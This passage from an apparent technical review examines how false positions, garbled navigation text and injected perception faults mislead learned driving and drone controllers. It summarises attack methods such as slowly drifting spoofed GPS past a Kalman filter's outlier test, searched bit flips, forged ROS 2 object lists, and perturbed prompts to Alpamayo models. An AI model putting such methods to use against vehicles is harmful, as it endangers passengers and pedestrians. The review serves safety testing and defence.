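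The smoothly varying error in the table looks more practical because an attacker needs only a few values to describe the whole curve, but the curve still has to fit inside one sweep. The researchers treated each sweep as lasting half a second because nuScenes labels its scans only twice a second. The real LiDAR completes a sweep in a twentieth of a second, so the same error would have to develop ten times as fast on a real car.

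Orientation errors did the most damage, and they are probably even harder to produce by spoofing radio signals. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which spoofing disrupted a sensor-fusion system's correction for gyroscope drift. Such an error would presumably build up slowly and rotate neighbouring slices by almost the same amount.

The experiment is good evidence that these two detectors were very sensitive to trajectory errors, whether caused by an intruder in the software or by badly synchronised sensors. It is much weaker evidence that someone with a transmitter could make a car miss a pedestrian. The researchers also scored each scan separately, so a tracker could not make up for a scan in which the detector missed an object.

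### Models that steer for the next target point

An end-to-end model needs to know where to go as well as what is on the road. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, studied models that drive in the CARLA simulator without a detailed map. These models receive their route as target points, which are map coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The software gives the model the next point's position relative to the car:

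g = Rᵀ(T − x)

Here T is the target point on the map, x is the car's estimated position, and Rᵀ rotates the difference between them to match the car's heading. If x is one metre too far to the left, every target point appears one metre too far to the right.

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to explain why these models drove well enough to complete most of their routes, which were about 1.5 kilometres long. The models learn by imitating recorded drives in which an expert stays in lane, so they should be unable to recover once small steering errors have taken them somewhere unfamiliar.

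To find out whether the target points were responsible, the researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, a model that combines camera and LiDAR data. One version received target points, and the other received only commands, such as to turn right at the next junction. They tested both in two simulated towns excluded from the training data and averaged the results over three training runs with three test runs each. The version with target points completed 84% of its route and never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane. The version with commands completed 56% and made one of these errors 0.86 times per kilometre. Training it on extra images from shifted and rotated cameras, a standard way to teach recovery, didn't increase the share of the route it completed.

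The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes and looked at the paths the models planned. TransFuser and another model, LAV, planned paths towards the nearest target point. When the researchers steered the car onto the pavement, TransFuser drove back to the road if it had target points but got stuck on the pavement if it had only commands. In the training data, the expert always drives through the target points, so heading for the next one almost always works.

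Steering toward the next target point fails when that point is a long way past a bend. TransFuser and a third model, TCP, then cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane. TransFuser had detected the road correctly, and its plan view of the lanes was quite accurate, but the part of the network that chose the path still followed the target point. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a step that averages the network's information over the whole scene and so discards the locations of things. When they replaced it with one that keeps locations, TransFuser completed 93% of its route and hit fixed objects about half as often. Adding the shifted and rotated training images cut collisions with fixed objects to a tenth of the original rate.

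### What a misplaced target point might do

Jaeger and colleagues never moved a target point out of its lane, so it is an inference from their results, though a fairly natural one, that a false position could mislead these models. If a model heads for the nearest point even when its own sensors show the road going elsewhere, shifting all the points a metre to the right could pull the car a metre to the right. That would be the same error as in Apollo, where the controller steers by the fused position.

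The researchers warn that relying on target points requires accurate localization and mapping, which CARLA provides but which may not be available on real roads. But their simulated position errors were random and averaged only 0.7 metres, and a filter related to the Kalman filter reduced them to less than 0.1 metres, so the model never received positions with a steady error of a metre or more.

*LEAD* (2025), a study of another end-to-end model, provides the closest support for the inference. When a target point was in the next lane, that model steered aggressively towards it and ignored the surrounding traffic and obstacles. It did the same when the point was inside a fixed obstacle. However, the model was generally not very sensitive to a point's exact location, so a shift of half a metre might have little effect, unlike a shift of a whole lane.

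As a remedy, *LEAD* gave the model the previous, current and next target points together. This should help if someone has misplaced a single point. It would probably help less against a false car position, because all three points would shift by the same amount and still line up with one another.

Target points also decide which way a car turns. *LaWanle* (2026) tests a model called garage, which normally receives three points 40, 60 and 80 metres along its route. A version trained without them passed 7, 19 and 29 percentage points fewer turns on three benchmarks, mainly because it chose the wrong direction. At 39% of the starts on one benchmark, it went straight on or turned the wrong way. A one-metre error changes the direction to a point 40 metres away by only 1.4 degrees, so a model like this may be fairly safe from small position errors. But points along a different street could plausibly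 cause something like the Model 3's false exit.

Even correct target points can worsen driving if they are chosen differently from those in training. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, drove better when the test software picked target points the same way as in the training data. UniAD's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for mistakes, rose from 19.8 to 26.1, and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. Some of the harm from a moved target point could therefore come from how much it differs from the training data.

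### A route drawn as a picture

A network can rely less on the exact route. *DeepGoal* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives its network a front camera image and a small picture of the planned route, like the one on a sat-nav screen. The network marks the area of the camera image where the car should drive next, and separate software combines this with laser data to choose the steering.

They expected ordinary GPS errors, so they shifted the route picture by random amounts and compared the marked area with where a human driver had gone:

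| Route offset | Overlap with the human's path | Centre line within the human's path | Difference in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 98.9% | 9.1° |
| 0 to 1 m | 76.5% | 98.4% | 9.9° |
| 1 to 2.5 m | 76.1% | 98.3% | 10.3° |
| 2.5 to 5 m | 75.9% | 98.4% | 10.5° |

An offset of up to 5 metres, more than a lane's width, barely changed the output. The route picture mostly gives a general direction, and the network has to find the road from the camera image. In another test, Ma and colleagues supplied fake routes with turns that did not exist, and the network still marked a sensible area along the road.

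This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The offsets were random, whereas an attacker would choose the most harmful direction and keep to it. The test was also open-loop, using about 25,000 recorded frames from a 4.8-kilometre route around a campus. It measured the marked area under these offsets, not the steering. A 5-metre offset is also too small to put the car at the wrong junction, and junctions are where a route matters most.

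DeepGoal and the target-point models differ in training data, design and test method, so the comparison can't show that the form of the route input explains their different results. It's still the most likely reason, because a target point gives the network an exact place to drive to, while a rough direction requires it to work out the rest from the camera images.

The camera can compensate for a wrong position only if the network keeps relying on camera images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the reverse for fog and other conditions that degrade those images. Its method adjusts an average of 0.11% of the network's parameters during the drive, using two signals. One is the gap between where the network had planned for the car to be and where the position data places it. The method keeps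 an adjustment only if it narrows that gap. On average, it recovered 36% of the path accuracy that the models had lost. But if the position data were false, the method would adjust the network to match it, and the check on each adjustment would use the same false position.

### Corrupted navigation commands

Some newer models take their route as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models receive camera images and a written prompt, and produce short written reasoning and a path. The later version, Alpamayo 1.5, also accepts navigation commands. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this text is garbled, as it might be after a speech-recognition error. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and added wrong characters, but kept the intended meaning.

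In the open-loop tests, they took 195 recorded driving samples and tried up to 100 garbled versions of the text on each. An attack on the path counted as a success if any version increased the average distance from the real car's path by more than a metre. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 were:

| Effect | Garbled main prompt | Garbled navigation command |
|---|---|---|
| Path more than 1 m worse | 11.5% | 12.4% |
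| Overall meaning of the reasoning changed | 42.2% | 36.3% |
| Reasoning at least twice as long | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| No reasoning at all | 8.8% | 2.3% |

Navigation commands were therefore about as vulnerable as the main prompt. But the figures measure how often an attacker could find a harmful version within 100 tries, and a successful attack on the path took about 13 tries on average. They don't apply to a command that an in-car system garbles by accident, which amounts to a single try.

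The effect on safety is less certain. The collision rate rose from zero to 8.3% in the cases where a garbled command spoiled the path, but if those cases were 12.4% of the 195 samples, or about 24, that is roughly two collisions.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on 50 simulated drives, using one random garbling at each step without searching. The car went significantly further off course in 72% of the drives with the original Alpamayo and 48% with version 1.5. These rates are higher than the open-loop ones, probably in part because small errors build up, but the two tests also defined success differently. The researchers report navigation-command results only for the open-loop test.

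None of this involved satellite positions, and a false position would produce a different kind of error. If a navigation system places the car on the wrong street, it gives a correctly spelled command for the wrong turn. The closest test in *ReasonBreak* used cleanly written malicious prompts. The models largely ignored them, and their paths were no worse than with the normal prompt. That result offers little reassurance about false positions, because a model is supposed to follow its navigation commands.

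The same difference limits the defence. The researchers greatly reduced the attacks' success by cleaning up the text with simple rules, such as removing odd characters and matching misspelled words to a short list. But these rules would not block a well-written instruction to take a wrong turn.

### A drone that steers by a false position

The most direct test of a spoofed position on a learned controller comes from drones. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, attacked a neural network that had learned by trial and error to fly to a destination without hitting anything. The network receives a depth image, which shows how far away everything in view is, along with the distance and direction to the destination. The software calculates both of these from the drone's estimated position:

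d = |p(destination) − p(drone)|

θ = direction from p(drone) to p(destination) − drone's heading

As with target points, a false position changes where the destination seems to be while the view ahead stays genuine. The network has to weigh an obstacle in the image against a destination that may lie behind it. Jung and colleagues argue that distance and direction have a large influence because they enter the network after it has condensed the depth image.

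The first test assumed an attacker who could feed the network any position and knew both the network and the drone's depth image. In AirSim, a flight simulator, this attacker searched for positions that made the network steer the drone toward an obstacle, and the drone crashed. Without the attack, it reached its destination. This shows that the network had exploitable inputs, but the attacker did not have to get the false positions through a fusion filter.

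For a more realistic version, the researchers measured how quickly false GPS data could drag the position estimate in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot with a Kalman filter. In a separate simulator, Gazebo, they moved the estimate by about a metre per second without triggering the filter's outlier test. (The paper gives the size of each step inconsistently, by a factor of ten, but the total drift of about 39 metres in 35 seconds agrees with the lower figure.)

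Another AirSim test shifted the position by 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds, always in the same direction. The obstacle was 100 metres away and the destination about 150. The drone hit the obstacle both when that obstacle was directly in the way and when the destination was 30 metres to one side. It avoided the obstacle in the matching flights without an attack.

Jung and colleagues went further than the car studies did with a learned controller, because they tested a false position in a closed loop. But they never ran the filter and the network together. They say that connecting the two was too difficult, so they used the limit from one simulator as a rule in the other. They also wrote the false positions into the software in both cases, and assumed that the attacker could track the drone's true position from outside.

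They illustrate the realistic attack with two layouts and give no success rate, so we can't tell how often it would work. A drone's task is also simpler than a car's in that the drone has no lane to stay in. Apart from avoiding obstacles, it has only the position of its destination to guide it. A network that drives a car can also see lane lines and kerbs, and DeepGoal's results suggest that this can make a considerable difference.

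## Injecting faults into perception outputs

A false input can change a neural network's output a great deal, slightly or not at all, depending on what the network has learned. To test how the rest of the car responds to a wrong output, a tester can avoid this uncertainty by changing the output directly. On the example street, the tester would delete the truck from the object list or change its recorded position, while the cameras and the LiDAR keep working normally.

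Fault injection works with any perception system that outputs a list of detected objects, because the planner receives the same list whether the detector missed a truck in fog or an intruder deleted the truck's entry. However, someone still has to find a real cause that could produce the injected error.

### Three causes of a false output

An attacker can deceive a sensor from outside the car, for instance with a sticker on a traffic sign or a laser that creates a phantom vehicle. The perception software then works as designed on bad data. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences, and more than 86% of the work targeted perception.

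False outputs can also come from faults, with no attacker involved. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, radar and LiDAR, also counts outside conditions that corrupt a sensor's data as faults. Faults can occur in the computer too, where cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip bits in the memory that stores a neural network. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, while it drove in a simulator. Random flips caused no collisions, and the car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as with no fault. When a search program chose which bits to flip and when, more than 85% of runs ended in a collision. The flipped bits corrupted only the network's predictions,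 but the rest of the software acted on those predictions.

The remaining cause is an intruder inside the car's software. According to *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), attackers can compromise a system before its code runs on a vehicle, through a malicious software package or a tampered build. Autoware's programs exchange messages through ROS 2, and according to *LLMSec-AV* (2026), anything with access to that network can publish messages unless the developers have set up optional security plugins. Without those plugins, an intruder could send the planner a forged object list, and the planner would treat it like a real one.

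### Why an intruder might leave the controls alone

An intruder who can rewrite the object list may have little need to do so, because the same access may allow a much simpler attack, such as disabling the brakes or stopping the engine. *S3A* (2012) describes how researchers at the University of Washington got into a car's internal network and did both, regardless of what the driver did. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey of ways to detect such intrusions, describes another team that stopped the engine of a moving vehicle with diagnostic commands.

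An attacker might alter perception outputs instead of attacking the control network because that network may be better protected than the rest of the car. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) assumed that it was encrypted and monitored, as they say it is in many commercial products. Altered perception may also be harder to notice. Object detectors often miss real objects for several frames in a row, so a missing pedestrian looks more like an ordinary mistake than brakes switching themselves off would. In the paper's simulations, malware that timed its interference with Apollo's perception caused accidents in 52.6% of runs, and random interference caused none.

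The strength of the first reply depends on the car. Autoware's control messages also travel through ROS 2, so without the security plugins, an intruder who can forge an object list can probably forge a steering command too. The argument about being noticed is more convincing, but the crash rate doesn't prove it, because that rate measures how much harm the interference did, not whether an accident investigator would have recognised it. The objection doesn't matter for ordinary faults such as flipped bits, because they involve no attacker who could choose an easier target.

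### AVFI

Fault injection is a long-established way of testing computers by deliberately causing errors and observing how the system responds. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied it to a complete simulated car. A single neural network, trained to imitate recorded driving, drove the car in CARLA using a front camera.

AVFI could inject four classes of fault:

- **Data faults** alter sensor readings or measurements such as the car's speed.
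- **Hardware faults** flip bits or corrupt a command on its way to the car.
- **Timing faults** delay messages, lose them or deliver them in the wrong order.
- **Machine learning faults** add noise to the network's internal parameters.

The researchers measured the effects on driving, such as the share of trips the car completed, traffic violations per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the first violation, which is how long the system has to recover. In their clearest early result, violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay in the network's output grew to 30 frames. The researchers call this "a mere 2 s", but a car at 14 metres per second covers 28 metres in that time.

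AVFI's network was end-to-end, so it had no object list to edit. The group's next tool, DriveFI, could change the outputs of individual modules. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) used it on two modular systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. DriveFI could alter an object's distance and class as reported by the camera, the LiDAR or the two combined, as well as lane types and the final throttle, brake and steering commands.

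### Why random faults did so little

DriveFI's simplest experiments injected faults at random. The table also includes the targeted campaign described below. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an object ahead or moved more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

| What the researchers injected | Result |
|---|---|
| A random error in DriveAV's graphics processor (2,400 runs) | No hazards |
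| One random wrong output in one frame | No hazards |
| Random wrong outputs for 10 to 100 frames | No hazards |
| One chosen output held at a wrong value for 10 to 100 frames | A few hazards |
| One wrong output in one frame, chosen by DriveFI (561 faults) | 460 hazards |

Only 1.9% of the processor errors changed a driving command without being caught, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, and the researchers expected a backup system to handle those failures.

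They attribute this resilience partly to new sensor data, which soon replaces a wrong value, and to Kalman filters and the controller, which smooth out what remains. Most driving situations also leave enough margin for the car to recover from an error. When DriveAV's throttle was wrong for 30 frames in a row, the car sped up and then braked harder than usual to compensate. A similar fault became hazardous when it occurred too late for the car to slow down.

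The effect of a fault also depended on the design of the perception system. Holding Apollo's lane output at a wrong value pushed the car outside its normal range of behaviour in 43% of runs. DriveAV was much less sensitive to missing lanes and objects, partly because it has a separate neural network that looks for drivable space. If a truck vanishes from the object list, that network can still detect that the road ahead is blocked.

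### Predicting which fault removes the safety margin

To find the rare harmful faults, Jha and colleagues first defined the car's safety margin, which they call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. They calculated the margin both ahead and to the side, treating the lane boundary as an object. A fault f is critical if the margin is positive without it and disappears with it:

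δ > 0 and δ(do f) ≤ 0

The expression "do f" means forcing one value to be wrong and letting the consequences follow.

Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second can brake comfortably at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 24.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 26 metres ahead, the margin is 1.5 metres. The systems in these tests processed 7.5 frames a second, so if the pedestrian disappears from the object list for one frame and the car doesn't brake, it travels another 1.9 metres and the margin falls to −0.4 metres. With the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the same fault would only cut the margin from 15.5 metres to 13.6.

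Simulating every possible fault at every moment would take far too long, so DriveFI predicts the result with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability rule for each variable. DriveFI's arrows follow the flow of data in the driving system, from the perceived objects and the car's measured motion, through the raw commands, to the smoothed commands that reach the car. The diagram repeats for three successive moments, with further arrows from each moment to the next. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose average is a weighted sum of its causes:

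x ~ N(μᵀπ(x), σ)

where π(x) stands for the causes of x, μ for their weights and σ for the spread. The researchers estimated the weights and spreads from simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults.

To test a fault, DriveFI takes one moment from a normal drive and sets one variable to its false value. It cuts the network's arrows into that variable, since the fault now determines its value, but keeps the arrows leading out. Variables that the fault can't affect keep their normal values. The network then calculates the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later, and DriveFI uses equations of motion to calculate a new stopping distance from them. If that distance leaves no safety margin, DriveFI adds the fault to a list to check in the full simulator.

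This method looks only one step ahead, so it suits sudden errors better than slow ones. It also treats the driving system as a set of weighted sums, which is a large simplification, so the simulator check is important.

### The faults DriveFI found

The researchers applied this method to three city scenarios driven by Apollo, with 2,400 frames each. They considered 41 types of fault per frame, such as doubling or halving a distance or making an object disappear. These were large errors, not the smallest ones that would cause harm. DriveFI selected 561 faults, and 460 of them (82%) were hazardous in the simulator. All 460 were in 68 of the 7,200 frames.

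One group of critical frames came from a scenario with a pedestrian. The car became unsafe when DriveFI removed the pedestrian or changed their class just as Apollo had detected them and added them to its world model. The tracker presumably had no earlier frames of the pedestrian to rely on. The car was also vulnerable just as it began to brake, when DriveFI made it accelerate instead.

Many of the 561 harmful faults were not in perception. The most common targets were the throttle (24%), the input to the controller that smooths the commands (18%), and the class of an object after sensor fusion (15%). The paper describes 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian. Some may have been near misses, because coming within a metre was enough to count and the median closest distance was 0.32 metres.

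The paper also reports a 3,690-fold speed-up, which compares the four hours DriveFI took to choose its faults with the 615 days needed to simulate all 98,400 candidates at nine minutes each. A speed-up over random injection can't be calculated, because the random single faults caused no hazards. Simulating the chosen faults took about another 54 hours, which reduces the reported speed-up to roughly 250-fold. The four hours also seem to exclude the random-fault runs used as training data. In one respect the figure understates the speed-up, because the 98,400 candidates came from one scenario, while the 561 faults came from three.

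Even at 250, the saving is large enough to make the search practical. But nobody ran the full 615-day search, so the number of critical faults DriveFI missed is unknown.

Researchers still use this kind of injection. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that connects real computing hardware to a simulated drive, then delays sensor data, misaligns sensors and flips bits in the processors.

### Six kinds of false perception

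DriveFI needed access to the source code of the system it tested. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) proposed a more general method in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, first released in 2025. They use "hallucination" for any false perception that the car's control software accepts as real, and they insert it between perception and control without modelling its cause. Their method can also invent objects, whereas some earlier models of perception error could only alter or remove objects that existed in the simulation.

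In the test, a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The driving simulator OpenDS ran the traffic, and a MATLAB program altered the perceived vehicles and controlled the car. The controller predicted when the junction would be clear, chose a gap and adjusted the throttle and brake to arrive during it. It had no other source of information to verify the perceived vehicles.

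The researchers ran 18,356 valid simulations, 9,661 with the injection module on and 8,695 with it off. The table compares the odds of a collision in the two groups.

| False perception | What the controller received | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real vehicle was absent | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Vehicles within a sector 40° to 60° wide were absent | 4.92 times |
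| Angular drift | Vehicles appeared 5° to 25° out of place | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle appeared that didn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Latency | The information was about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Every vehicle's distance from the junction was wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Missed detections caused the most collisions, which makes sense for a controller that has to find a gap. The published figures imply that about 1.3% of normal runs ended in a collision, compared with around 6% of runs with missed detections.

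These ratios understate the effect of a false perception when it occurs. The researchers gave each false perception a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In half of the test conditions, the program randomly selected whether to inject it only once, at the start of the run, so on average fewer than one in five of those runs contained a false perception. The odds of a collision were no higher than normal at 1% and 5%, but were 8.5 times as high at 50%.

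The paper also reports that the injections reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 metres to 7.02. This result is much less convincing than the collision figures, which rise with the probability, because the reduction in distance was about as large at a probability of 1% as at 25%. In the runs with a single random choice, the average fell by 1.73 metres, but it would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres even if every run that actually contained a false perception had ended with the vehicles touching. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps how the software behaved with the module switched on.

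The ranking also depends heavily on this particular junction. Shifting the vehicles 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but shifting them to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.3 seconds made no significant difference, while 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. When the missing or invented vehicle was third in line, collisions were less common than normal. The effect of linear drift is uncertain, with the data compatible with anything from a modest reduction to nearly three times the normal odds. A car following a truck could be far more sensitive to a wrong distance than one choosing a gap in crossing traffic.

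### A pedestrian Apollo lost

The researchers in these experiments inserted the errors, but perception software also makes errors on its own. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) looks for such errors in Apollo 7.0 by fuzzing, which means making many small changes to a test and keeping the versions that reveal something new. The program added, removed, moved and turned pedestrians, animals and vehicles in the LGSVL simulator, and compared Apollo's object list with the objects actually in the simulation. It did not alter the list or the sensor data.

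After 1,200 runs of five seconds each, the researchers let the most dangerous-looking ones continue for up to 45 seconds. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, and Apollo braked too late. Half a second of braking at 4 metres per second squared takes only 7 km/h off a car's speed.

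This resembles the fault DriveFI injected when it removed a pedestrian at a critical moment. The main difference is that Apollo's lapse lasted longer than one frame, so the planner had time to commit to a new path. In one of the other runs, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road and hit it, and in another it stopped for an object that did not exist.

The study can't show how often this would happen on a real road, because the program searched for difficult scenes. The simulator also couldn't supply radar data, which Apollo 7.0 normally uses along with its cameras and LiDAR. In the median run, Apollo detected pedestrians in only about 30% of frames, compared with 80% for cars. The pedestrian rate is surprisingly low for a system already carrying passengers, so the simulated sensor data may be partly responsible.

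## Small detection errors that make a planner fail

Apollo missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames before the collision, so a perception test on that drive would have shown a problem. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a car can also crash when its perception scores very highly. It applied adversarial perturbations to the list of objects that the planner receives, instead of to an image or a laser scan. DriveFI looked for harmful faults, and Nascimento and colleagues injected false perceptions at random, but neither tried to keep the perception score high.

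### The search problem

The search needs a score, a rule and a set of errors. The score m(ŷ, y) compares the perceived objects ŷ with the true ones y over a whole drive, and equals 1 if they match exactly. The rule function r(τ) is negative if the drive τ breaks a driving rule. For collisions, it could be the closest distance to another vehicle minus the smallest distance allowed. At each moment, the researchers can introduce three errors for every vehicle j:

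eⱼ = (xⱼ, φⱼ, fnⱼ)

where xⱼ shifts the vehicle's position, φⱼ changes its heading, and fnⱼ removes it from the list. The problem is to choose the errors that

maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

Nobody could check every combination of errors, so the method searches for crashes with higher and higher scores. Each crash it finds proves that the planner can fail at that score, but a crash with a higher score may exist.

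### From a missing vehicle to a small error

Small random errors rarely cause a crash, so the search for ones that do starts from a crash and works back towards perfect perception. The Boundary Attack, a method of fooling image classifiers, inspired this approach.

They first run the simulation once for each vehicle, with that vehicle removed from the list for the whole drive. If the car crashes when a vehicle is missing, they shorten the period it is missing by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible times. Suppose the car crashes when an oncoming vehicle is missing for all of a ten-second drive. If the crash still happens when the vehicle disappears at 5 seconds but not when it disappears at 7.5, the program next tries 6.25. Six runs narrow down the latest harmful starting time to within 0.2 seconds. The program then finds the earliest moment at which the vehicle can reappear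 without preventing the crash.

A random search then improves the score further. The program restores detection of the vehicle for a random part of the gap, adds small errors to the detected position and heading, and calculates the new score. If the score rises, the program reruns the simulation and keeps the change only if the car still crashes. The search gradually replaces missed detections with small position errors, which lower the score less.

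### A tracker with a one-second memory

The length of a detection gap matters because a tracker sits between the detector and the planner. The tracker in this study keeps an undetected vehicle for up to a second, moving it at a constant velocity, and then deletes it. If the detector misses an oncoming car for 0.8 seconds, the planner still receives a position for it. That position may be slightly wrong. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared throughout the gap, it ends up 1.3 metres short of where the tracker places it.

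If the gap lasts 1.3 seconds, the oncoming car is missing from the planner's list for the last 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the two cars get 3 metres closer in that time.

Whether those 3 metres matter depends on the timing. The planner makes a decision every second, which is also the tracker's limit, so a 0.3-second absence could easily fall between two decisions. But if the absence coincides with the decision to turn across the oncoming lane, the car may pull out.

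### How the nuScenes score treats gaps

Sadeghi and colleagues used the nuScenes detection score (NDS), a standard measure for detectors:

NDS = (1/10) · [5·mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, E))]

Half of the nuScenes detection score is the mean average precision (mAP), which covers missed and false detections. The other half comes from the average errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a car is parked) for the objects the detector finds.

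NDS treats every frame separately, so it is the same whether a detector's misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a car is in view for ten seconds, at 20 frames per second, and the detector misses it in 26 of the 200 frames. The tracker bridges the misses if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, they form a 1.3-second gap and the tracker deletes the car's track.

The researchers therefore also used a modified score:

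NDS-t = ½ · [NDS + (1 − L)]

where L is the longest continuous gap as a fraction of the time the object is in view. If NDS is 0.93 in the example, NDS-t is 0.96 for the scattered misses and 0.90 for the continuous gap.

This is an improvement, but L measures a fraction, not a number of seconds. If the same car stays in view for 40 seconds, the penalty for a 1.3-second gap falls from 0.065 to 0.016, although the gap is just as dangerous. Neither score depends on when the gap occurs or whether the missing car is in the way.

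### How well the planners' perception scored when they crashed

The tests ran in the CARLA simulator, with errors modelled on those of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. To imitate it, the researchers used a perception error model, which takes the true scene and produces the objects that the detector would probably report. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expresses such a model as

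PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true scene and ε the error. No images are involved, which is useful because, as Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, point out, simulated camera images differ a lot from real ones.

Sadeghi and colleagues trained their model on BEVFusion's results for real nuScenes recordings. They then adjusted the driving system until 100 random samples from the model caused no collisions in any scenario, so that ordinary detection errors would not make it crash.

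They tested two planners. One calculates an optimal path, and the other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following traffic. The search made both crash in every scenario:

| Planner and scenario | Missed detections after bisection | NDS after maximising NDS (missed) | NDS-t after maximising NDS-t (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
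| IDM: following a car | 172 | 0.81 (148) | 0.88 (63) |
| IDM: following a car that overtakes | 69 | 0.94 (67) | 0.98 (35) |
| Optimising: overtaking with oncoming traffic | 63 | 0.96 (22) | 0.97 (2) |
| Optimising: right turn at a T-junction | 70 | 0.97 (27) | 0.98 (6) |
| Optimising: left turn across traffic | 48 | 0.98 (1) | 0.97 (1) |

Each drive contained several hundred detections. Most of the failures scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's results on held-out real recordings. Most of those found by maximising NDS-t scored higher than BEVFusion did on any of these recordings.

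In the left turn, the planner crashed after a single missed detection. The tracker would have bridged that gap, so the position and heading errors must have caused the crash. When the program maximised NDS-t, these errors averaged 0.12 metres in position and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in heading. These averages understate the errors when the cars were close together, because the program concentrated its errors in those moments. If nearly all of the position error fell in 40 of the 383 detections, it would average more than a metre in those 40. The researchers also noticed the program shifting a vehicle's position a little further in each successive frame, which the tracker presumably treated as real movement.

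Several differences weaken the comparison with BEVFusion. The program could only change a vehicle's position or heading, or remove it, so size and velocity were always exactly right, and the researchers set the attribute error to zero. Perfect scores on those three terms contribute 0.3 to NDS, whereas BEVFusion's scores presumably include errors in size and velocity. The program also never added a false vehicle, and the scenarios were much simpler than real city traffic.

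Some of the published NDS-t scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. After bisection in the first scenario, the planner had missed 172 of 465 detections. If the misses formed one continuous gap, as the method implies, NDS-t could be no higher than 0.71, but the published score is 0.85. The counts of missed detections are probably a more reliable measure of how small the errors were.

The simulation was also only partly closed-loop. The tested car responded to the false perceptions, but the other vehicles made the same movements in every run and did not brake to avoid it. The researchers found very little difference between this and a full simulation, because these scenarios involve little interaction.

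### Isolated failures

The researchers tested how fragile each failure was by randomly switching detections on or off and adding noise to the positions. As these disturbances grew, the share of drives that still ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores fell more slowly. So the error sequences close to each failure appear to score almost as well without causing a crash.

This makes any one of these failures very unlikely to happen by chance, but there may be many of them, and nobody can add up their probabilities. Random testing doesn't establish the total either. The planners had passed 100 random samples per scenario before the search made them crash, but no crashes in 100 samples is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

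Under the perception error model, the failures were quite plausible, with likelihoods in the top 5% of those for real recordings. But a sequence with very few errors can have a high likelihood and still be rare. Suppose a detector sees a car in 90% of frames, independently each time. Over 100 frames, the most likely single sequence is 100 detections in a row, yet that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. The usual result contains around ten misses, which can be arranged in a huge number of ways. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that a high likelihood does not give the probability of a failure. They argue that, although they can't show the total probability of failure to be dangerously high, nobody can show it to be safely low.

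The failures are also hard to exploit because they are isolated. An attacker outside the car, using a laser or a sticker, would have to produce the right error in the right frame, and a small deviation would usually prevent the crash. An intruder in the software could write exact values but would still have to predict the traffic. The search program didn't have to predict it because it could replay the same few seconds repeatedly.

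An attacker also has no reason to keep the NDS high, because a car on the road can't calculate it without knowing what is really there. Deleting the oncoming car from the perception output for three seconds would be simpler, and it is harmful over a much wider range of timings. Small errors are mainly a problem for developers who use a high detection score as evidence that a planner is safe.

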